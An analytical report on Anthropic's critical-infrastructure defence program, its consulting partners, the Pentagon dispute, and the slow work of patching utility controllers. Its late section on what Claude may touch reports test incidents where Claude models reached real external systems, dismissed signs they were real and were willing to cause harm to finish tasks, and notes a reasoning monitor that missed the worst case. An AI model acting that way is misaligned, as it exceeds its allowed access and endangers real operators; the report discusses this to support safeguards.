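Accenture does not appear to have said what it will do in the CIDP. On 21 October, two weeks after the program's launch, Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute launched a separate project, the Community Cyber Resilience Foundation. It will give up to 500 US water, electricity and gas utilities free Dragos software, hardware to run it, training and help with installation, which gives some idea of what small utilities lack. The launch followed a surge of attacks on more than 100 US water systems.

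The three founders committed about $10 million in money and services, or roughly $20,000 for each of the 500 utilities. If a consultant costs $250 an hour, that would buy 80 hours and leave nothing for the hardware. Utilities can join if their annual revenue is below $100 million. Accenture counts more than 50,000 of these, so the first phase can reach at most 1% of them. The offer is still generous to a utility with no security staff. It also shows that free software isn't enough, because somebody has to install it and teach people to use it, and the same is likely true of Claude. The foundation has no stated connection to Anthropic.

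### Deloitte and PwC

Deloitte and PwC are best known as auditors, but both have large consulting businesses that advise on security in factories and utilities. Each is a network of partnerships that publishes revenue only for broad lines of business, so outsiders can't easily tell how large the industrial practices are. Deloitte has about 470,000 people worldwide and PwC about 360,000.

Auditing experience helps with some of this work. Checking whether a power company reviewed its patches every 35 days is much like checking whether it approved its invoices. That experience is less useful for deciding whether a relay can restart safely, and both firms hire engineers for questions like that.

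In October 2025, Deloitte and Anthropic announced that Deloitte would make Claude available to all of its roughly 470,000 people. They also planned to train and certify 15,000 of them and to set up a centre of specialists to help teams move from trials to regular use. This made Deloitte one of Anthropic's largest customers by number of users. The 15,000 specialists, about 3% of the staff, are a better guide to what clients might get, because an accountant's access to Claude does not help protect a substation. The specialists serve every industry, and only some of them are likely to know anything about OT.

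The Next Web's *Anthropic commits $100M to Claude Partner Network* described Deloitte as an "enterprise AI deployment partner" in the network of firms that help businesses adopt Claude.

PwC's current agreement is newer. Anthropic's *PwC is deploying Claude to build technology* (2026) announced on 14 May that PwC would roll out Claude Code and Cowork, starting with its US teams. Most of the announcement covers building software, handling company takeovers and reorganising departments such as finance.

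It does include one claim about security. Anthropic wrote that PwC's work with Claude had sped up incident response "from hours to minutes", and that AI agents were reviewing code and containing threats automatically. Anthropic didn't give the number of incidents or explain what "response" covers. Reading an alert and judging it serious might well take minutes, but rebuilding a utility's servers after ransomware takes days or weeks, even with Claude.

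Automatic containment also needs different rules in a plant, where wrongly isolating the SCADA server does far more harm than wrongly isolating an office laptop. PwC could help the CIDP by working out with Rockwell or Hitachi which machines an agent may isolate without asking and which it must leave to an engineer.

Both firms' obvious strength in the CIDP is their reach, since they already advise the boards that would have to pay for the repairs.

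### Booz Allen and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Booz Allen Hamilton, of McLean, Virginia, is the smallest of the four, with about $12 billion in revenue in the year to March 2025. About 98% of that came from the US government. Roughly half was for defence, about a third for civilian agencies and the rest for intelligence.

Booz Allen's civilian work includes a large role in CISA's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program, which gives agencies tools to find the devices and flaws on their networks. For the military, it helps secure systems that include the power and water equipment on bases. Large bases have their own substations, pumps and boilers. In 2016 Booz Allen published a long review of the Ukrainian blackout that connected the blackout to earlier attacks on railways, mining companies and broadcasters.

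This experience fits the Cyber Mission's work on "protecting government systems," which Anthropic included under critical infrastructure. That work has received less attention than the power grid. Booz Allen would be an obvious choice for it, but the firm's largest customer spent much of 2026 in a dispute with Anthropic.

In the dispute, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to permit its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic argued that the government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that powerful AI could combine these records into a full picture of anyone's life. It accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but did not think current models were reliable enough for them.

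On 27 February 2026, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. A week later, the Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'*). Such a designation lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its contracts. The government had previously aimed such measures at foreign companies. An industry group whose members include Nvidia, Amazon, Apple and Anthropic's competitor OpenAI objected to using the designation in "a procurement dispute" (ARY News, *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight*).

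The scope of the designation matters a great deal to Booz Allen. Anthropic argued that it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, not everything a Pentagon contractor does. On that reading, Booz Allen could use Claude to check a private utility's firewall but not to do the same job on an army base, and it would have to keep the two kinds of work apart and be able to prove it. If the designation covered the whole company, Booz Allen could hardly have joined the CIDP, since it would have risked about half its revenue for a program with eleven members. Its decision to join suggests that its lawyers accepted something like the narrow reading or expected the dispute to end.

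To limit the disruption, Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models to the Pentagon and the national security agencies "at nominal cost", with help from its engineers, for as long as the switch to other suppliers required and the government allowed.

Anthropic also went to court. In late March, a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the president's order and the designation, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law. That spring, *Anthropic Remains Lone Holdout As Pentagon Signs Up Seven AI Firms* reported that the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk but treated Claude Mythos as a "separate national security moment". President Trump had been friendlier, saying a week earlier that Anthropic was "shaping up".

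By late October, Anthropic had an agreement with the government's purchasing agency, so civilian agencies seem to be able to buy Claude again. The agreement does not settle the Pentagon's position, so a Booz Allen team that wants to use Claude on a military contract would still need to check whether the designation applies.

The designation probably matters less for fixing flaws. If Claude finds a mistake in a Logix controller and Rockwell releases a patch, an army base can install the patch like any other customer. Many bases also buy their electricity and water from private utilities, which can use Claude freely. The dispute mostly affects work inside bases, such as reading network maps or planning repairs, which is the kind of work Booz Allen does.

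### Who gains when a consultancy recommends Claude

A utility hires a consultancy partly because it wants advice from someone who isn't selling the equipment. The consultancies in the CIDP have a weaker claim to independence when they advise on AI, because they earn money by helping clients adopt Claude, whether or not they sell the licences themselves. They have also spent a lot on training people for that work.

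In March 2026, Accenture expected its work with newer AI and data partners such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir to more than double, according to Bloomberg Government's *Accenture Sees Work With Biggest AI Partners More Than Doubling* (2026). AlphaSense's *Accenture PLC Earnings*, a summary of the company's results, reports that revenue from eight such partners more than doubled over the year and bookings more than tripled. Neither source gives a separate figure for Anthropic. Anthropic also encourages this business with its $100 million for the partner network. The Next Web described consulting firms as a main channel through which large organisations adopt new technology.

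Nobody has to be dishonest for this to happen. A consultant who has just finished a course on Claude will naturally see uses for it. If the water utility had $50,000 to spend, it could pay for a Claude-based review of its firewall rules, or it could replace the stuck float switch, remove the modem and add a second login check to remote access. Those three fixes would probably protect the town better, but they would earn the consultancy much less.

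Accenture's main answer is that it works with everyone. On its results call, it described its relationship with Anthropic as non-exclusive and claimed to be the leading partner of the top three AI developers. It said it also supports open-weight models, which customers can run on their own computers. This is a fairly good answer to the worry that Accenture will push Claude when a competitor's model would do better. It doesn't address the float switch, because Accenture earns more from any of the models than from a $200 part.

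Accenture probably has a stronger reason to recommend Dragos than Claude. The deal valued Dragos and the two smaller companies at about 20 times their combined annual recurring revenue of $208 million, a price that only makes sense if sales grow a lot. The promise to keep Dragos vendor-neutral protects a plant with Siemens controllers, but it is less reassuring for a plant choosing between Dragos and Nozomi on an Accenture consultant's advice.

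In September, Accenture agreed to evaluate Anthropic's frontier models independently, with each company committing at least $1 billion over five years, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026). Accenture's independence matters even more in this role. If it judged a new version of Claude harshly, it could hurt the business of its own 30,000 trained staff. But $200 million a year is less than 0.3% of Accenture's revenue, so it could displease Anthropic without much financial harm. Auditors have long faced a similar conflict because the companies they audit pay them, and it took strict rules and some famous failures to control it.

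US audit rules restrict the other services that Deloitte and PwC may sell to listed companies they audit, and forbid close business relationships with those companies. A large power company may therefore have to keep its auditor out of parts of its security work. But the rules exist to protect the audited company's accounts, so they do not stop Deloitte from recommending Claude to a utility that another firm audits.

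Booz Allen already works under a more useful rule from government contracting. A firm that writes the specification for a federal system generally may not supply that system. A utility could apply the same rule by hiring one firm to assess the plant and barring it from bidding for the repairs. It could also ask for the price of every recommendation and the cheapest alternative the consultants rejected. A large power company can easily do both, but a small water utility may find only one firm willing to take the job and would then have to get its second opinion from a neighbouring utility or a state agency.

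## Getting a fix into a running plant

Whichever firm finds a flaw or writes the fix, somebody still has to install the fix on equipment that is in use, such as a controller running a pump. Suppose a regional water utility has 40 pumping stations, each with one controller of the same model. On 1 September the manufacturer discloses a flaw that lets anyone on the plant network stop these controllers, and releases corrected firmware. The utility has two maintenance windows a year, starting on 1 April and 1 October, and its crews can update 15 controllers in each. The numbers are invented, but the steps are typical.

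| Date | What happens | Founding partners that could help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | The manufacturer publishes the flaw and the new firmware | Equipment maker |
| 3 September | The utility's engineer reads about it | Consultancy or industrial security specialist |
| 17 September | The engineer has a list of the 40 affected controllers | Industrial security specialist |
| 18 September | A new firewall rule limits which computers can reach them | General security vendor |
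| 12 November | The engineer finishes testing the firmware on a spare controller | Equipment maker or consultancy |
| 1 April | Crews update 15 controllers and check the pumps | Equipment maker or consultancy to install; industrial security specialist to watch the traffic |
| 1 October | Crews update 15 more | The same |
| 1 April of the next year | Crews update the last 10 | The same |

The last ten stations stay vulnerable for 19 months after the patch comes out. The average controller stays unpatched for about 12 months. The first October window passes unused because the engineer is still testing.

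### Hearing about the flaw and finding the controllers

Two days is quick for a utility with one security engineer. The US government usually coordinates between large technology vendors and utilities, but Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the government had spent the past year cutting resources at CISA, the agency that would lead that coordination.

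According to S&P Global (2026), the White House launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle on 14 July to send federal agencies and private companies "prioritized and actionable" information about threats and repairs, using models such as Anthropic's Mythos. For a small utility, how the warnings are ranked may matter more than how fast they arrive, because an engineer who gets 200 a week will probably stop reading them.

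Next, the engineer must find the affected controllers. Suppose the purchase records list 52 of this model, and 40 of those run the faulty firmware. Monitoring software can read most version numbers from network traffic, but some stations may report to the control room over a slow radio link that carries only water levels and alarms. Someone has to drive to those stations and plug in a laptop, which is why the list takes two weeks to compile.

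### Testing on a spare controller

The engineer loads the new firmware and a copy of the pump program onto a spare controller in the workshop. A small calibrator supplies the current in place of a pressure sensor. If the stations have the same 8-metre tanks and settings as the town's water plant, the pump output should switch on when the current drops below 10 milliamps (3 metres of water) and off when it rises above 18 milliamps (7 metres). A current of zero should trigger a broken-wire alarm.

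The engineer also checks that the SCADA server can still read and change the settings, and that the controller restarts properly after a power cut. The controller then runs for several weeks because some faults, such as a slow loss of free memory, appear only after days of operation.

A workshop test can't reproduce everything in the field. A station may have a discontinued radio modem from 2009, or a pump motor that causes electrical interference. A careful utility would therefore update one unimportant station next, with an operator there to run the pump by hand, and wait before updating the others.

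Neither Anthropic nor the partners appear to have explained how they will test fixes without disrupting utilities, a gap Sabin pointed out at the CIDP's launch.

Sharing the testing could make it much cheaper. If 300 utilities use the same controller with the same modem, there is little reason for each to test separately whether new firmware breaks the connection. Rockwell or Hitachi could test common combinations and publish the results. Claude could read the pump program and propose test cases that an engineer might forget, such as a power cut while the tank is nearly full. It could also compare recordings from the old and new firmware. PNNL plans to use its Claude-based agent to check whether patches work, which would help with the separate task of confirming that the flaw is gone.

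Faster testing gains the utility nothing if the engineer finishes on 5 November instead of 12 November, because the crews still wait until April. But if the engineer finishes before 1 October, every controller gets its patch six months earlier.

### Installing the firmware and checking the pumps

At each station, the crew saves the controller's program and settings and switches the pump to manual control. They then load the new firmware, which takes a few minutes. On many controllers this erases the program, so they reload it. They should carry a spare controller, since a power failure during the update can leave the original unable to start.

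The settings are easy to get wrong. Suppose an operator raised the tank's switch-off level from 7 to 7.5 metres in July, and the crew reloads a backup from May. The controller then runs without errors but uses the old level. This does little harm at a water tank, but the same mistake on a chlorine pump could change the dose for a whole town.

The crew then watches the tank fill and drain once under automatic control. A four-hour cycle may take longer than all the other work at the station and limit how many stations the crews can finish in a window.

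The monitoring company also needs to know the schedule. A firmware update looks much like an attack in network traffic, so an analyst who hasn't been told about the work might get 15 false alarms in a week. But if the analyst ignores all alerts during maintenance, an intruder could use the same week to load a malicious program. It is safer to give the analyst a list of the stations, laptops and times involved, and have them investigate anything that doesn't match.

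Equipment makers and consultancies already sell this kind of field work, and Dragos now lists "device remediation" among its products. The utility's operators still have to decide whether the pump is behaving normally, because they know how it normally runs at that station.

### Three times as many flaws

Now suppose that AI triples the number of flaws. Instead of one, the utility learns on 1 September of three, each in a different type of device, and it has 40 devices of each type. It still has two windows a year and can still update 15 devices in each. The table compares this with some other changes to the example:

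| Case | Devices to update | Windows needed | Last device fixed after | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw, as above | 40 | 3 | 19 months | 12 months |
| One flaw, testing finished before the first October window | 40 | 3 | 13 months | 6 months |
| One flaw, 20 updates per window | 40 | 2 | 13 months | 10 months |
| Three flaws in different devices | 120 | 8 | 49 months | 28 months |
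| Three flaws in the same controllers, fixed by one firmware release | 40 | 3 | 19 months | 12 months |

With three times as many flaws, each in a different device, the last device waits more than four years for a patch. Total exposure, measured in device-months without a patch, rises from 490 to 3,360. This is almost seven times as much because three times as many devices wait, on average, more than twice as long.

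The result is even worse if the flaws keep coming. The utility can make 30 updates a year, and each such flaw requires 40. At one flaw a year, it was already falling behind by ten updates a year before AI found anything. At three flaws a year, the backlog grows by 90 updates a year.

The utility can still benefit from knowing about the flaws. If only 15 of the 120 devices are urgent, it can fix those in the first window and protect many of the others with firewall rules. It also helps a great deal if all three flaws are in the same controllers, because the manufacturer can fix them in one release. But if a new release arrives between windows, the 15 controllers that the crews updated in April may need another visit in October, when the crews had planned to update 15 others.

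The example also suggests that Anthropic's on-site engineers could do the most good by helping crews update more controllers in each window. If crews updated 20 instead of 15, perhaps because the engineers had prepared backups and checklists in advance, the last controllers would get the fix six months sooner.

### How long real plants take

The 19 months are invented, but measurements of real equipment also show long delays. A 2017 study by Wang and colleagues of more than 100,000 industrial devices exposed to the internet found that fewer than 30% had moved to a corrected version within 60 days of a flaw's disclosure. URGENT/11 is a group of flaws in an operating system that many industrial devices use. In December 2020, about 17 months after the flaws became public, the security company Armis reported that 97% of the affected OT devices were still unpatched.

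Both figures call for some caution. Operators who leave a controller open to the internet are probably less careful than most, and Armis sells products for protecting unpatched devices. Neither study covers the period since AI began finding large numbers of flaws. Still, an average wait of a year looks realistic.

Attackers are much faster. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, which the industrial consultant Patrick Miller published on 1 December, describes a campaign that Microsoft reported in October. A China-aligned group used an AI attack tool against the Microsoft 365 systems of more than 2,250 organisations, and in several cases gained privileged access to cloud systems in under three hours. The campaign targeted office and cloud systems rather than pump controllers, but an intruder who gets into office systems that quickly may have many months to look for an unpatched controller.

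Miller concluded that industrial operators should make sure attackers can't reach the equipment, because they can't solve this by patching faster. CISA's Binding Operational Directive 26-04 sets out four questions for deciding which flaws to fix first. According to Ampyx Cyber, operators control the answer to only one of them, the question about exposure. The internet-scanning company Censys has counted 134,000 industrial control systems exposed to the internet.

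This is good advice for the utility with 120 unpatched devices. If ten of them are open to the internet, the engineer could probably put those ten behind a single secured access point within a week without stopping a pump, but all 120 would still need patches.

Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association told S&P Global that patches and other responses have to speed up as much as attackers have. A utility can't install patches that much faster unless it can update controllers while the pumps keep running. Some large plants can do this because a standby controller takes over during the update, but a small pumping station often has only one controller.

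### Who pays

Since the launch, Anthropic does not appear to have said who will pay for the computing or whether partners get free access to its models.

Even with free and unlimited use of Claude, the utility would have to pay most of the cost of a fix. Suppose that its spare controller costs $8,000, that testing takes 100 hours, and that two people each spend four hours at each of the 40 stations. At $100 an hour, testing costs $10,000 and the visits cost $32,000, so the total with the spare is $50,000. Claude might save some of the testing hours, but the utility would still have to pay $40,000 for the spare and the visits.

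Anthropic does not appear to have published liability terms for the CIDP, so it is also unclear who would pay if a fix that Claude wrote stopped a pump. Constantin reported that Anthropic caps its liability at $1,000 for its separate scanner for open-source code. A similar cap in the CIDP would leave nearly all the risk with the partner or the utility.

Two other Anthropic programs do have published funding. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* describes a program for state, local, tribal and territorial governments that started in June. Anthropic announced the second, the Defender Advantage Fund, on 21 August in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

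| | State and local program | Defender Advantage Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to $15 million in Claude credits | $35 million in Claude credits |
| Recipients | Governments, with possible extra places for large local bodies such as power, water, transit and port districts | Organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their software |
| Size of each award | Up to $100,000 for smaller governments | No published limit; a small number of larger pilot grants come first |
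| Purpose | Finding and fixing flaws with publicly available models | Patching widely used projects, automating scans and patches, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack |
| Other help | Weekly training and support from Anthropic's technical staff | None announced with the fund |

The state and local program is closer to what the water utility needs. A town that runs its own waterworks could apply, though a privately owned water company presumably could not. If each recipient got $100,000, the money would cover 150 recipients. The program started when local governments were losing federal security funding, including a grant program made for them.

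The Defender Advantage Fund would help the utility indirectly. It might pay for Claude to fix a flaw in a free software library that a manufacturer had built into its controllers. The manufacturer would then have to put the corrected library into new firmware, and the utility's wait would start at that point.

Both programs give credits, which pay for using Claude and cannot buy a spare controller or a technician's overtime.

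Other groups are trying to fund the people who do security work. DEF CON Franklin, a volunteer project that grew out of the DEF CON hacker conference, is seeking charitable grants to pay security companies to protect rural water systems. Its founder said the federal government ultimately needs to step in (Geller, 2026, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems*). The Department of Energy already funds one program of this kind, in which the American Public Power Association assesses the security of local electric utilities. An assessment can identify 40 controllers that need updating, but the utility still has to pay for the visits to update them.

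### What Claude should be allowed to touch

Claude could in principle do most of the update itself. It could read the advisory, test the firmware, load it into the 40 controllers and watch the tanks fill. The utility could then work through the list with far fewer people, and it would lose that benefit if this were forbidden.

Anthropic's experience in 2026 is a strong reason for caution. In September, it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done, but it found that they tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real, and that they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. In a simulated repeat, newer models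 behaved this way less often, but still at rates Anthropic called concerning.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. The tested models also lacked the safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released versions. This is fairly reassuring for a utility that asks Claude to summarise advisories, but less so for red teaming, in which a partner tells Claude to attack, and some partners have used models with reduced safeguards.

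The workshop test has the same weakness as Anthropic's tests. Suppose the engineer tells Claude that it is working with a spare controller and can try anything, but somebody has left a cable between the workshop and the plant network. Claude may then be able to reach all 40 live controllers. If the spare doesn't respond, Claude might try the next address on the network, which belongs to a real pump. The engineer should unplug the cable rather than rely on what Claude has been told.

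Several safeguards Anthropic adopted after the first incidents would carry over well. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August 2026, asks outside testers to use isolated environments with no internet access by default and verify the isolation before every test. Testers should state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet"), because a claim such as "You do not have internet access" may be false. They should also confirm that the task is possible, since a model that can't finish a task as intended often looks for another way. For the utility, that means checking that the spare controller is switched on.

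Anthropic also built a monitor for models that try to break out of a test. It blocks the attempt before the action runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This works well in a workshop, but ending the task halfway through a firmware update on a live controller could leave the station without a working one. It is better for an engineer to install firmware on a live controller with the manufacturer's ordinary update tool, because the tool does the same thing every time.

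Human approval helps but is not enough. Anthropic tested a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning, and the monitor missed the most serious incident because it accepted the model's conclusion that nothing real was at stake. An engineer who reads only Claude's explanation before approving an action could make the same mistake. The engineer should check the controller's address and the proposed change against the plant's own records.

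For updates too, the safest limit is to give Claude no access to live equipment. It could still work freely on a disconnected spare and write a test report for an engineer to check and use. Anthropic's software scanning product already has a similar limit, since a person must approve every patch it suggests.

This limit may loosen over time. Anthropic is also previewing a standard for AI agents that operate physical devices, and its first users are scientific laboratories and advanced manufacturers. Many laboratories can repeat a failed experiment, so they are better places to learn to use such agents than a town's water system.

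### Results so far

Neither Anthropic nor any of the eleven founding partners appears to have published results from the CIDP by early December 2026, when the program was two months old. A utility that received a patch on launch day could easily still be waiting for its next maintenance window, so the lack of published results is only weak evidence that the program isn't working.

The closest published result comes from the state and local program. StateScoop reported Anthropic's statement that one state's security team had used the company's products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours. StateScoop did not report how many the state had fixed.
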